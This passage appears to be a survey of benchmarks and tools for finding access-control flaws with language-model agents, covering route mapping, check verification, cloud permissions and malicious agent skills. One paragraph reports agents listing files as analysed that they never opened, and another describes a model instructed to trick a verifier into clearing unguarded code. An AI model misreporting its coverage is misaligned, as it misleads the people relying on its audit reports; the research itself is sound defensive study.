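Duarte and colleagues measured recall with BAC-BENCH, their benchmark of 30 disclosed access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects. Eighteen of the flaws are in Python code and the rest are in TypeScript or JavaScript. Half are IDORs, and another ten are cases of missing authorization. The applications are large, with a median of 151,000 lines of server code. (Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, use the name BAC-BENCH for an unrelated set of 46 flaws, which tests repairs.)

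ABSENTIA analyzes source code without running the application. An agent first identifies the framework, the database library and the login system. It also works out how the application restricts who can see which records, for example by ownership or by role.

Two more agents then read the routing code independently and write search patterns for routes, database queries and authorization checks. These patterns must be specific to each application. In Indico, a conference-management system, routes appear in calls to `_bp.add_url_rule`, which a search for the usual Flask syntax would miss. A conventional program runs both agents' patterns and combines the matches into a map of the files and lines behind each route.

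Next, ABSENTIA gives each route to an agent of its own. The agent follows the code from the route into the functions and data it uses, and then works in a fixed order, which Duarte and colleagues call invariant falsification. For the invoice route described earlier, it would go roughly as follows:

1. State what the route should guarantee: only the account that owns an invoice can read it.
2. Find the code that enforces this. The route has `@login_required`, which checks only that the caller has logged in.
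3. Describe a request that the route would accept and the guarantee forbids, such as a customer who owns invoice 5310 asking for 5311.

If the agent can describe such a request, it reports the route. A last stage looks for flaws that involve two routes, such as an upload route that lets the user choose the file's name and a download route that uses stored data without checking it. None of the 30 benchmark flaws involves two routes in this way, so the recall figures do not measure how well that stage works.

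### Why the undirected agent found so little

Duarte and colleagues compared ABSENTIA with two static analyzers and with an agent that could explore the repository freely. Every version that used a model ran on MiniMax-2.5.

| Reviewer | Flaws found (of 30) | Found and absent after repair | Average reports | Confirmed by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 213 | – |
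| Undirected agent | 3 | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Route by route, without falsification | 18 | – | 119 | 41% |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 | 77 | 51% |

CodeQL and Semgrep have authorization rules that look for a framework's standard guards, but they cannot determine whether a guard is the right one for a particular record. In two cases, ABSENTIA reported the same flaw in the repaired code, so it had probably misidentified the original flaw. Its recall was 63%, but the test included only 30 flaws, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 78%.

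The undirected agent could take up to 200 turns but used an average of 59. It declared itself finished in 24 of the 30 runs and filled its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) in the other six, so the turn limit did not cause the low recall. Even if every turn had covered a different route, 59 turns would reach only about a quarter of the 220 routes in the median application.

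Giving the same model one route at a time raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. This is strong evidence that most of the undirected agent's misses came from its search, because the model could recognise those flaws when it didn't have to choose what to read. The agent may still have opened some of the relevant files and skimmed them without considering access, as Duarte and colleagues do not report which files it read. The route-by-route version also used far more computing, and they did not test the undirected agent over many sessions with the same total amount of computing.

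Semgrep's later tests support the same conclusion. *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared models given only an IDOR prompt with models inside Semgrep's own product, which lists an application's routes and directs the model to them. It scored each set-up by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). GPT-5.5 scored 20% alone and 61% in the product, while Opus 4.8 scored 28% in Claude Code and 53% in the product. These are single runs by a company testing its own product, and the product does more than list routes, so the whole gap can't be attributed to better search.

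Agents can struggle to find the right code even when they know what to look for. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu et al., 2026) gave agents the published description of each vulnerability and asked them to locate where a request enters the program and where the damage occurs. On the 31 hardest cases, the best combination of model and tool, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, located 23%. Of the 347 failures across nine such combinations, 27% named neither of the correct files, and another 30% named at least one correct file but none of the correct lines. Some of the failures may be near misses, because a location had to be within five lines to count. The benchmark also covers many types of flaw, not only missing authorization checks.

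An agent's own account of what it has read is also unreliable. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of the files they had opened. In 10 of 47 audits, the agent listed files as analysed that it had never inspected. In one audit of libtiff, an image library, it reported analysing all 34 files but had skipped a whole group of them. The vulnerabilities it reported were all in files it had read. A team can therefore take the findings seriously but judge coverage from the record of opened files rather than the agent's claims.

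Some security teams already direct their agents for this reason. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes a fixed sequence of separate Codex or Claude Code sessions. The company chose this over telling one agent to find vulnerabilities and letting it "wander off".

### Flaws that agents read but misjudge

Once a system has mapped an application's routes, misjudging those routes becomes a larger problem than failing to map others. ABSENTIA missed 11 of the 30 flaws. Three were on routes it had not mapped. In the other eight cases, an agent examined the vulnerable route but did not report the flaw. The three unmapped routes came from different frameworks, and Duarte and colleagues found no common cause.

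They then repeated the mapping with Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model than MiniMax-2.5, but it still found none of the three missing routes. Given the 27 routes that MiniMax-2.5 had mapped, Sonnet 5 reported 22 flaws instead of 19. It caught four that MiniMax-2.5 had missed and missed one that MiniMax-2.5 had caught. A gain of three could easily be run-to-run variation, so the test gives little evidence of how much a better model helps. Tests that point an agent at a single endpoint require no search, so they measure only its judgment.

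The test of code changes by Yang and colleagues, which includes the newer GPT-6 sol and Claude Opus 5.5, comes close to that. The agents rarely failed to open the right file, because the change they were reviewing almost always included it. Even so, the eight agents found on average only about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of the memory-safety flaws. Recall fell from about 70% when the cause was in one file to under 40% when it involved five or more. Authorization checks are often spread over several files too, though the projects tested were not web applications.

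Newer models seem to be improving at this kind of judgment. With the same tool and effort setting, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Some of the largest gains were in finding logic errors.

### The work of checking the reports

ABSENTIA produces an average of 77 reports per application, and someone has to check them. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed about half of a sample, and the human expert who audited its decisions confirmed 42%. The two agreed on 85% of the 73 audited reports that both judged to be about authorization. ABSENTIA gives most of its reports its highest confidence rating, so the ratings don't help much in deciding which to read first.

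Invariant falsification cut the average number of reports from 119 to 77 without losing recall on the disclosed flaws. Its effect on precision is less clear. Opus 4.8 confirmed 41% of reports without falsification and 51% with it, while the human reviewer confirmed 43% without it and 42% with it. If the human figures are right, the step removed real and false reports in about the same proportion, so it saved review time partly by discarding real findings. The human sample is too small to show whether precision improved.

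At either rate, roughly 1,000 of the about 2,300 reports from the 30 runs would be real, which is surprisingly many. The number of distinct flaws could be lower, because several runs covered versions of the same project and different reports may describe one flaw. Duarte and colleagues have not yet passed the findings on to maintainers, so no maintainer has judged them, and some accurate reports may describe flaws too minor to fix.

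The results in GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* suggest that many would be. GitHub's Security Lab ran a similar system with GPT-5 models on 40 repositories, mostly multi-user web applications. The system divides each repository into components and has a model suggest likely problems in each. A fresh session then audits each suggestion and is told that it may find nothing wrong.

Of the model's 1,003 suggestions, 139 passed the audits, and 91 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. The researchers checked those 91 by hand, rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, and kept 19. Precision was 78% if minor flaws count as real, but only 21% of the reports were worth sending to a maintainer. Some of the false reports arose because the model overlooked one of an application's several layers of authentication. GitHub has no recall figure either.

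On its first run, GitHub's system found a privilege escalation in Outline, a program for shared documents. The route that adds a group to a document required only permission to edit the document, when it should have required permission to manage the document's users. An ordinary editor could therefore gain administrator rights by giving them to a group they belonged to. The model had to compare the route with permission rules in other files to find this flaw.

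ABSENTIA's model fees are small compared with the cost of the labor needed to check its reports. The median cost of a run was $44, or about $0.20 per route, and the range was $2 to $316. At ten minutes per report, checking 77 reports would take almost 13 hours. A team can save some of the fees on later versions by reusing results for routes whose code has not changed. In the median update, ABSENTIA could reuse results for 37% of routes. This share varied from at least 70% in nine updates to none in eight, because some updates changed a file that most routes depend on.

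### Differences between runs

Running ABSENTIA repeatedly helped less than one might expect for a system that uses a language model. Duarte and colleagues tested it five times on each of the eight smaller applications. It found four flaws every time and missed two every time. Of the other two, it found one in four runs and the other in three. The flaw found in four runs had appeared in all of the first three, so a three-run test would have made the system look more consistent.

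All eight applications have fewer than 100 routes. For the larger ones, the only evidence comes from the experiment on reusing results, which was in effect a second attempt to find all 30 flaws. This attempt found 21 flaws instead of 19, including four new ones, but missed two found the first time. Six of the 30 results changed, which is a lot when comparing two systems on one run each.

Results from other set-ups vary more between runs. GitHub's researchers recommend running their system several times, possibly with different models, because a second run sometimes gives entirely different results. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 scored an F1 of 23.8% on IDORs, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 26.8%. Semgrep could not tell whether the newer model was worse or scored lower by chance.

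A model can give consistent results and still miss most flaws. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) ran five models five times each on a single application with 27 known IDORs. GPT-5.5 found the same 15% of the flaws in every run, so repeating the run added nothing. Kimi K2.7 was less consistent and averaged 16% per run, but its five runs combined found 26%.

### When there are many flaws to find

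A reviewer may also stop looking after it has found a few problems. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested this with files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. They had a model insert one, three, five or nine flaws into each file, then asked five other or identical models to name every type of weakness present. These are some of the recall figures:

| Model and language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
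|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini, C | 90% | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini, JavaScript | 95% | 55% | 39% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

GPT-4o mini named fewer than three flaws on average when a C file contained nine. Each file fits easily in a prompt, so the model had all the code, and unopened files do not explain these misses. Asking about one route at a time might help here too, because the model would have fewer problems to list at once.

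The evidence has several weaknesses. Recall in Python did not fall steadily, and for Llama it was highest with nine flaws. Mistral Small 3.2 has exactly the same results in Python as in C, which is almost certainly a copying error. Precision was close to 100% in nearly every test, which is implausibly high for models choosing among 25 types of weakness and may mean that the scoring ignored wrong answers. Qwen2.5-32B, the model that inserted the flaws, may not have inserted all nine, which would lower measured recall even for a perfect reviewer. All five models are small or old by current standards.

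Semgrep tested five newer models on an application with 27 IDORs. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models each found 14% to 16% of them per run. Four flaws were found by every model and 19 by none. Together the models found eight, only one more than Kimi K2.7 found alone, so combining models helped little. Semgrep's own product found two of the 19 that all the models missed. Semgrep chose this application because it was the hardest of its four and did not vary the number of flaws, so the test cannot show whether having many flaws lowered recall.

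About half of the 19 missed flaws involved authorization spread along the path of a request, and the others were simple. The models found every missing ownership check in the code for downloading files, but missed the same mistake in the code for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep attributes this to training, because insecure file downloads are a standard example of an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

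That is plausible, but the models may also have stopped after finding the file flaws, or never have examined the other routes. Semgrep tested whether the models depended on familiar names by renaming parts of the code, and the models still reported most of the flaws they had found before. But Semgrep's example leaves the method name `get_file_by_id` unchanged, so a model could still tell that the code retrieves a file. Giving the models the missed routes one at a time, as ABSENTIA does, would help distinguish these explanations.

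By August 2026, newer models were finding more. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on four codebases with 144 known IDORs. Of the models run without Semgrep's product, Claude Opus 5 found the most, 38%, with 77% precision. GPT-5.6 Luna found 34% for about $3 a run, compared with $22 for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos each found 14%, but Mythos's result can't be fairly compared with the others because it ran inside a tool that looks for every type of vulnerability and was scored by a different method.

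The software around a model still mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three tools. In a separate comparison on the same flaws, Semgrep (2026) reported 60% recall for its own product, at a lower precision of 58%. The product found 63 confirmed flaws that Mythos missed, 40 of them in all three runs. Semgrep built both the benchmark and the product, and it acknowledges that the rule for matching reports to known flaws affected its results enough to justify rerunning the tests.

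## Telling a working authorization check from a faulty one

Some routes contain an authorization check that runs, looks correct and stops nobody, so a reviewer can read the right code and still approve it. Yang and colleagues found an example with FLINT in an open-source business-intelligence platform. Users of the platform create personal access tokens, which let programs such as scheduled jobs act on their behalf. In simplified form, the code that deletes a token looks like this:

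```python
def delete_token(caller, token_id):
    described = {"id": token_id,
                 "owner": caller.id}      # not the stored owner
    if not may_delete(caller, described):
        raise Forbidden()
    db.execute("DELETE FROM tokens WHERE id = ?", token_id)
```

The permission function needs the identity of the token's owner. The code should get this from the database, but it passes the caller's identity instead. The function therefore always checks whether callers may delete their own tokens, and it always approves. The last line then deletes whichever token the request specified. Any logged-in user who learns the identifier of someone else's token can delete it, even in another organisation, and the victim's automated jobs stop working. A query that searches only the caller's own tokens would fix this, and the platform already uses one on a neighbouring route that renews tokens.

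The check is convincing because it uses the right permission library, specifies the right action and object type, and rejects the request on failure. A reviewer has to ask where the value of `owner` came from to see the problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the language model inside FLINT, reported no flaws when the researchers showed it this code in a single prompt. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission check.

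### Why models accept a plausible check

Other models make similar mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested agents on 40 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities at Airbnb, many of them in authorization. GPT-5.5 found 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers read the logs of the cases that only GPT-5.5 caught. In some, Sonnet 4.6 found a reassuring sign nearby, such as an authorization annotation on a similar method, and stopped without confirming that it covered the code in question. In others, it identified strange code but treated it as a matter of style. For example, code that it called unconventional let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in.

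Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 25 tool calls per change, so it usually read a fair amount of code. Claude Opus 4.7, which found only 17.5% of the flaws, opened no files for 12 of the 40 changes. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri do not report how many of Sonnet's misses involved a reassuring check.

A controlled experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) helps explain why a model might stop looking. Liu and Gao gave models C and C++ functions with notes about the checks in them. Some of the notes were false, listing a vulnerable function's missing check as present or a repaired function's new check as missing. They compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations.

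False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. In a follow-up with seven newer models, the rate fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy and sometimes improved it. A model told that a check is missing tends to look for it and find it.

The models could often spot a false assurance but did not check for one. Deepseek-chat disputed the false assurances in only 28% of its answers while judging whether a function was vulnerable, but refuted 76% of them when Liu and Gao had it verify each claim in a separate call. Giving it the results of those checks raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify helped in an early test,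 but the gain did not recur on other functions.

This experiment concerned memory errors, and a written claim that a check exists differs from code that resembles one. The experiment still gives a reason to verify each check separately, as FLINT does, instead of relying on a model's overall verdict.

### How FLINT verifies a check

FLINT's language model first identifies the functions that handle requests. FLINT collects each function's code, the functions it calls and any guards attached to its route. The model then lists the stored objects that a request can select, each place where the code reads or changes them, and each line it identifies as restricting who may do so. It has to quote those lines exactly, and the prompt tells it not to judge whether the route is vulnerable.

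A conventional program, the verifier, takes the list of accesses as given. It accepts a check only if the code shows that the check

- applies to the logged-in caller,
- concerns the object that the code accesses,
- stops the request if it fails, and
- is strong enough, so that permission to read a record does not count as permission to delete it.

To test the first two conditions, the verifier traces every value in the check back to its source. For the token deletion, it finds this:

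| Value | Source |
|---|---|
| `caller` | The login session |
| `owner` in the description | The login session |
| `id` in the description | The request |
| The token's stored owner | Not used in the check |

Since no value comes from the stored token, the result cannot depend on who owns it, and the verifier rejects the check.

A genuine check must also cover every path to the access. FLINT represents the caller's authority over an object as a number from 0 (none) to 3 (full). Reading requires at least 1, and creating, changing or deleting requires at least 2. A verified check raises the number for the code that follows it, and where several paths lead to the same access, the verifier keeps the lowest number. Consider this example:

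```python
if record.owner == caller.id or request.args.get("force"):
    delete(record)
```

The ownership comparison has an authority of 3, but the alternative, adding `force` to the request, has an authority of 0 because anyone can do it. The check's overall authority is therefore min(3, 0) = 0, which is too low for a deletion.

FLINT clears an access only when verified checks provide enough authority. Otherwise it reports a definite finding, or a lead if the answer depends on a check that the verifier can't decide. Before finishing, the verifier gives the model each uncleared access, the objection to it and any missing code. The model can then cite another check, which has to pass the same tests. In the token example, the model cited no check at first, then cited the permission function to justify the deletion, and the verifier rejected that justification.

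Yang and colleagues prove that FLINT never clears an access based on the model's output alone, but the proof assumes, among other things, that an ordinary permission function really decides whether the caller may access the objects passed to it. The proof also covers only the accesses that the model listed, so the verifier never checks a deletion that the model missed. The verifier also needs a suitable rule for each way a check can be misleading. When the researchers switched off the rule against descriptions built from the caller's identity, FLINT cleared the token deletion.

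### Vulnerable and repaired versions compared

The main comparison was a paired test on 69 endpoints (request-handling functions) with publicly fixed flaws, drawn from 35 projects. FLINT, the single-prompt audit and both coding agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The figures are averages across projects because one project supplied 15 of the pairs.

| Reviewer | Flagged before the fix | Flagged after the fix | Pairs separated |
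|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| FLINT, definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| FLINT's list without verification | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| Single-prompt audit | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| CodeQL (no Go code) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both coding agents separated more pairs than FLINT, finding more of the flaws and raising fewer false alarms on repaired code. FLINT keeps reporting an endpoint when it cannot verify the new check, whereas an agent can read the same check and judge it adequate. Claude Code cost four to five times as much as FLINT, but still only 0.19 yuan (about three US cents) per endpoint.

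With the same model, Claude Code separated more than twice as many pairs as the single prompt did, so the model's limits do not fully explain the prompt's poor score. The agents could open any file and work over many steps, and they used their default settings, while FLINT ran the model at low reasoning effort. The test cannot isolate the effect of each difference.

FLINT outperformed the single prompt almost entirely because of its verifier. Asking a model to list the checks it sees does little by itself. When the researchers accepted the model's list without verifying it, FLINT separated only 38.8% of pairs, compared with 36.7% for the single prompt.

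CodeQL scored zero because it had no rules for ownership of individual records in the languages tested. Semgrep flagged vulnerable and repaired endpoints about equally often, so its warnings were almost useless for telling whether the fix was present.

The researchers pointed each agent at a single endpoint. Duarte and colleagues' undirected agent had to search whole applications and found only 3 of 30 flaws. It also used a different model and was tested on different flaws, so having to search may not fully explain the gap.

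FLINT's score is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers developed FLINT while running it on these pairs, which probably raised its score. The fixes were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, which could help every LLM reviewer here. The number of false alarms also varies between runs. When the model wrote its lists a second time, FLINT again flagged 61 of the 69 vulnerable versions, but it flagged 34 repaired versions instead of 21.

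Changing the model made an even larger difference. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, FLINT separated only 29.6% of pairs, partly because the model more often listed no accesses. The researchers had written the prompts with the smaller model. A team that upgrades the model inside a fixed procedure therefore needs to retest the whole system.

### Whether reports identify the faulty access

Yang and colleagues also tested the tools on 41 endpoints with previously unreported flaws, which no model could have learned from a published advisory. Codex flagged 40 of the endpoints, Claude Code 34 and FLINT 33. But FLINT correctly identified the access at fault most often, for 28 endpoints, compared with 23 for Codex and 21 for Claude Code. Location matters because a developer sent to the wrong line may add a check that leaves the real flaw open.

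The scoring may understate how well the agents did. A report counted only if it gave a location within five lines of the faulty access, so an agent that explained the flaw correctly but pointed to the start of the handler would get no credit. The researchers also collected these flaws while developing FLINT, which may have favored it. FLINT's lead of five over Codex could also be due to chance.

In a larger set of new flaws, 32 cases contained a misleading check, one that left the access open, and 43 had no check beyond login. FLINT identified the faulty access in 56% of the cases with a misleading check and 63% of those without, compared with 47% and 58% for Codex and 38% and 51% for Claude Code. All three did worse when a misleading check was present, but the samples are too small to show that the check caused the difference. Both agents found the token-deletion flaw that the single prompt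 had missed.

### Fixes altered to stop working

In a further test, the researchers took real fixes and changed each one so that the original attack worked again. Some altered fixes required a weaker permission than the operation needed. Others checked a user other than the caller, or logged a failed check and carried on. Every reviewer gave an answer for 31 of them:

| Reviewer | Weaker permission (19) | Wrong user (4) | Failure ignored (8) | Altered fix flagged and real fix cleared (31) |
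|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Codex CLI | 18 | 4 | 8 | 23 |
| FLINT | 13 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Single-prompt audit | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Reviews with the single prompt caught nearly every case where the code ignored a failed authorization check, but missed most cases where the check required too weak a permission. A reviewer can see an ignored failure in the lines around the check, but has to know what the application's permissions mean and which one the operation needs to recognise that a permission is too weak.

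Weaker permissions were also FLINT's main difficulty. Its verifier distinguishes reading from writing, but an application may have separate permissions for viewing a workspace, its logs and its secrets. FLINT queries the model about such cases and can add a finding, but it missed two altered fixes because the weaker permission's name did not make clear that it only allowed reading. Overall, Claude Code flagged 27 altered fixes and Codex flagged 30, compared with 24 for FLINT, but neither agent's lead over FLINT is statistically significant.

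### Several agents voting on paired code

*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether a group of specialised agents could catch flaws that a single prompt misses. It used 100 vulnerable and 102 repaired samples of Python code, covering many types of flaw besides authorization. Four agents using Claude Opus 4.5 examined each sample, one each for security, correctness, performance and style. MultiVer flagged a sample if either the security agent or the correctness agent raised a warning.

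It flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable samples, more than a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, but it also flagged 85% of the repaired samples. Its precision was 48.8%, slightly below the 49.5% that a reviewer would get by flagging every sample. Its warnings were therefore not useful for telling whether the code was still vulnerable.

| MultiVer set-up | Vulnerable samples flagged | Repaired samples flagged |
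|---|---|---|
| Either agent's warning is enough | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| The same, without retrieved examples | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Weighted vote of all agents | 37.7% | 35.3% |

Changing the set-up changed how often MultiVer gave warnings but did not help it tell vulnerable samples from repaired ones. Rajan argues that the high recall is worth the false alarms in a security audit, since a missed flaw can lead to a breach. That argument would be stronger if MultiVer had flagged vulnerable samples more often than repaired ones, but a team could get the same recall by flagging 83% of the samples at random.

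Rajan attributes the false alarms to pairs that differ by a single validation call. Functions such as `get_url()` and `get_safe_url()` both handle web addresses, and the model reacts to that risky operation in each, overlooking the working check. In 7 of the 18 missed samples, the model accepted a function that appeared to make input safe but failed in unusual cases.

MultiVer used Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and judged single functions, so newer agents that can read a whole repository may do much better. The agents in the FLINT test clearly did, although on different code. Still, MultiVer's results show that adding reviewers can raise recall without improving judgment, especially when one warning is enough to flag the code.

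### Attempts to mislead the verifier

FLINT's safeguard depends on the verifier rejecting false claims, so Yang and colleagues tested it with 2,926 fabricated claims about checks, then with 50,903 claims from a model instructed to get the uncleared accesses accepted. None of them made the final verifier clear an access that the researchers knew was unguarded.

Earlier versions were less reliable. In the first of the 34 rounds with the adversarial model, the verifier cleared three of 34 known flaws, and the researchers added rules in response to such failures. Later, after adding rules from their own probing, they ran 27 rounds, and three still exposed a new weakness, the last in a version they had already declared final. Other weaknesses probably remain, so FLINT's clearance alone does not show that an endpoint is safe.

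### New flaws and the number of reports

FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications. The researchers confirmed each with a working attack on their own copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest suitable privileges. In 41 cases the code checked the wrong object, in 40 it had no check, and in 12 it relied on a user identity supplied in the request. Most of the flaws (82) only let an attacker read data, while the other 30 let an attacker create, change or delete something.

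A flaw in a commerce platform let staff take over administrator accounts. The code for updating a customer required permission to manage customers, but it looked up the account among all users. A staff member could therefore change an administrator's email address and then reset the password. The model dismissed the finding as needing no further check. FLINT kept it in the report because the permission concerned the staff member's role and did not limit which account they could change.

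FLINT can also compare an endpoint with similar ones. In a Mattermost plugin, the code for deleting and editing a comment checked who owned the comment, but the code for restoring a deleted comment did not. Mattermost has confirmed this flaw.

On whole applications, however, FLINT produces many reports. Across five applications with 786 request handlers, it cleared 335 handlers and reported at least one definite finding in 385, about half. That leaves someone an average of 77 handlers to check per application.

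FLINT ranks its findings, but a high rank does not guarantee a real flaw. The researchers read the 24 findings that the model had classified as open to attack and judged eight real or plausible, seven minor and nine wrong. Precision was 33%, or 63% if minor problems count. All five previously known flaws in these applications appeared among the reports, but a team that read only the top group would have missed two of them.

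Ten of the 335 cleared handlers also carry some risk because they call code that may access data the model never listed. A later version of FLINT marks such handlers as leads.

### Testing the check with two accounts

Running an attack can settle whether a particular check works. Yang and colleagues used two accounts on a test copy of the business-intelligence platform to confirm that one user could delete the other's token. The same user could not renew that token, because the renewal route looked it up correctly.

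Liu and colleagues use this approach in their benchmark of access-control repairs. To test for unauthorized reading, they put a unique marker in the victim's record, send the attacker's request and look for the marker in the response. To test for unauthorized changes, they inspect the database after the request. They also confirm that legitimate users can still do what they are permitted to do, because a patch that blocks everyone would also stop the attack.

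Such tests are useful for fixes written by AI, because even the best agent in that study, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, repaired only 79% of the flaws. But a tester needs a working copy of the application and accounts with the relevant roles. A successful attack proves that the check is faulty. If the attack fails, the check stopped that request, but another route or input may still get past it.

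## Detecting excess permissions and operating-system privilege escalation

A test with two accounts will not reveal that a component has more access than it needs, because the system is supposed to allow everything the component does. The excess access matters when an attacker takes over the component and gains its unused permissions, or when the component's author uses them for something the user never wanted. In operating-system privilege escalation, by contrast, a flaw lets an ordinary user gain administrator access that nobody granted.

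### Comparing granted permissions with used ones

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, describe a task-management program made of five small cloud functions that share one database table. All five have the same permissions. In simplified form, one of them looks like this:

```python
# Granted to every function:
#   Query, Scan, GetItem, PutItem, UpdateItem, DeleteItem

def list_tasks():
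    return table.scan()      # needs only Scan
```

To find the excess, a reviewer lists every cloud call the function can reach, looks up the permission each call needs, and subtracts these required permissions from those granted. If G is the set granted and R the set required, the excess is G \ R. Here G has six permissions and R has one, so five of the six (83%) are unnecessary. An attacker who gained control of `list_tasks` could change or delete the tasks, although the function only reads them.

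Subtracting one list from the other is easy, but compiling the two lists can be hard. Policies often contain wildcards, and `s3:*` grants more than 100 actions on Amazon's file storage. The permission that a call needs can also depend on its arguments. For instance, reading an old version of a file requires a different permission from reading the current one.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta automated the comparison with CodeQL, without a language model. Of 789 open-source cloud applications, 376 (47.7%) had permissions that their code did not appear to need. The researchers also report that 18.8% had unnecessary permissions useful for privilege escalation, but their own counts don't support that figure. They found permissions useful for escalation in 93 applications (11.8%), and 19 of those needed them, so 74 (about 9%) had them unnecessarily.

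They deployed several of the applications with reduced permissions and compared 31 functions before and after. They found one genuine failure, caused by a call inside third-party software that their analysis could not see. They did not measure precision or recall against hand-labelled policies.

### Language models and Kubernetes roles

Another way to find out which permissions a program uses is to check its logs. In *KubeGuard*, Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues (2025) did this for Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs across many machines and assigns each a role listing what it may do. They gave a language model the role and a summary of the logs, and had it propose a role with fewer permissions. The proposed roles had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95.3% with GPT-4o and 80.8% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

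Both are older models, and the test covered only two applications. Logs also record only what has already happened. If a program restores backups once a year, its logs for an ordinary week will not include any use of the permission to do so, and the model may recommend removing that permission. Source code analysis can find that use even if the code has never run.

Rule-based scanners do not perform especially well on Kubernetes files. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) tested ten, and only Trivy and KICS reached an F1 score of 69% or more. Checkov scored 55% and KubeLinter 47%. These scores cover every kind of misconfiguration, so they can't be compared with KubeGuard's. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) trains a model on the scanners' output, which makes comparison even harder because the model may learn to miss the same problems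 the scanners miss.

A repair can also satisfy a scanner's rule without reducing anyone's access. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined repairs that language models wrote for Terraform files, which describe cloud systems. In nine cases involving one Checkov rule, the repaired file passed the scan but still contained a wildcard covering every resource. A reviewer who compared the effective permissions before and after the repair would have noticed the remaining wildcard.

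### Skills that AI agents install

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The scripts run with the agent's permissions. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025 and scanned 31,132 of them. Their scanner, SkillScan, flagged 3,671 (11.8%) for privilege escalation.

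That label covers three things, which the researchers counted in a smaller sample of 1,218 skills: requesting more access than the skill's stated purpose requires (94 cases), running commands as administrator without clear justification (41), and reading stored passwords or keys (52). They rate excess access requests as low in severity and usually a sign of carelessness. The 11.8% is therefore the share of skills that deserve a closer look, and most of them are probably not attacks.

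SkillScan first selects candidates with fixed rules and ready-made text classifiers, then has Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge them. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand to test it:

| Method and target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone, any vulnerability | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| Full SkillScan, any vulnerability | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Full SkillScan, privilege escalation | 84.6% | 81.2% |

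The full system raised fewer false alarms than the rules alone but missed more real problems. Only 32 skills in the test had privilege escalation. SkillScan found 26 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 65% to 91%. The published precision can't be exact, because with 26 correct reports, four false ones would give 86.7% and five would give 83.9%. For vulnerabilities in general, the researchers give recall a margin of error of about five percentage points, which would be right for 200 vulnerable skills. The test had 63, so the margin should be nearly twice as wide.

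Three later studies tested scanners on the narrower question of whether a skill is malicious. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner with and without a small language model. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) tested Skill-Scanner with larger models, and *SkillGate* (2026) tested two tools on a collection in which only 9.1% of the files were malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Sound skills flagged |
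|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco, with Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |
| Skill-Scanner, GPT-5.4 | 98% | 57% |
| Skill-Scanner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 39% |
| ClawVet | 89% | 50% |
| SkillScanner, rules only | 47% | 17% |

Some of these rates are calculated from other published scores, and each study used its own set of skills, so small differences between studies mean little. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, adding the small model made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures. The larger models still flagged many safe skills. GPT-5.4's precision was 63% in a test where half the skills were malicious. If only 9.1% had been malicious, as in *SkillGate*, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15%.

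### Escalation flaws in operating systems

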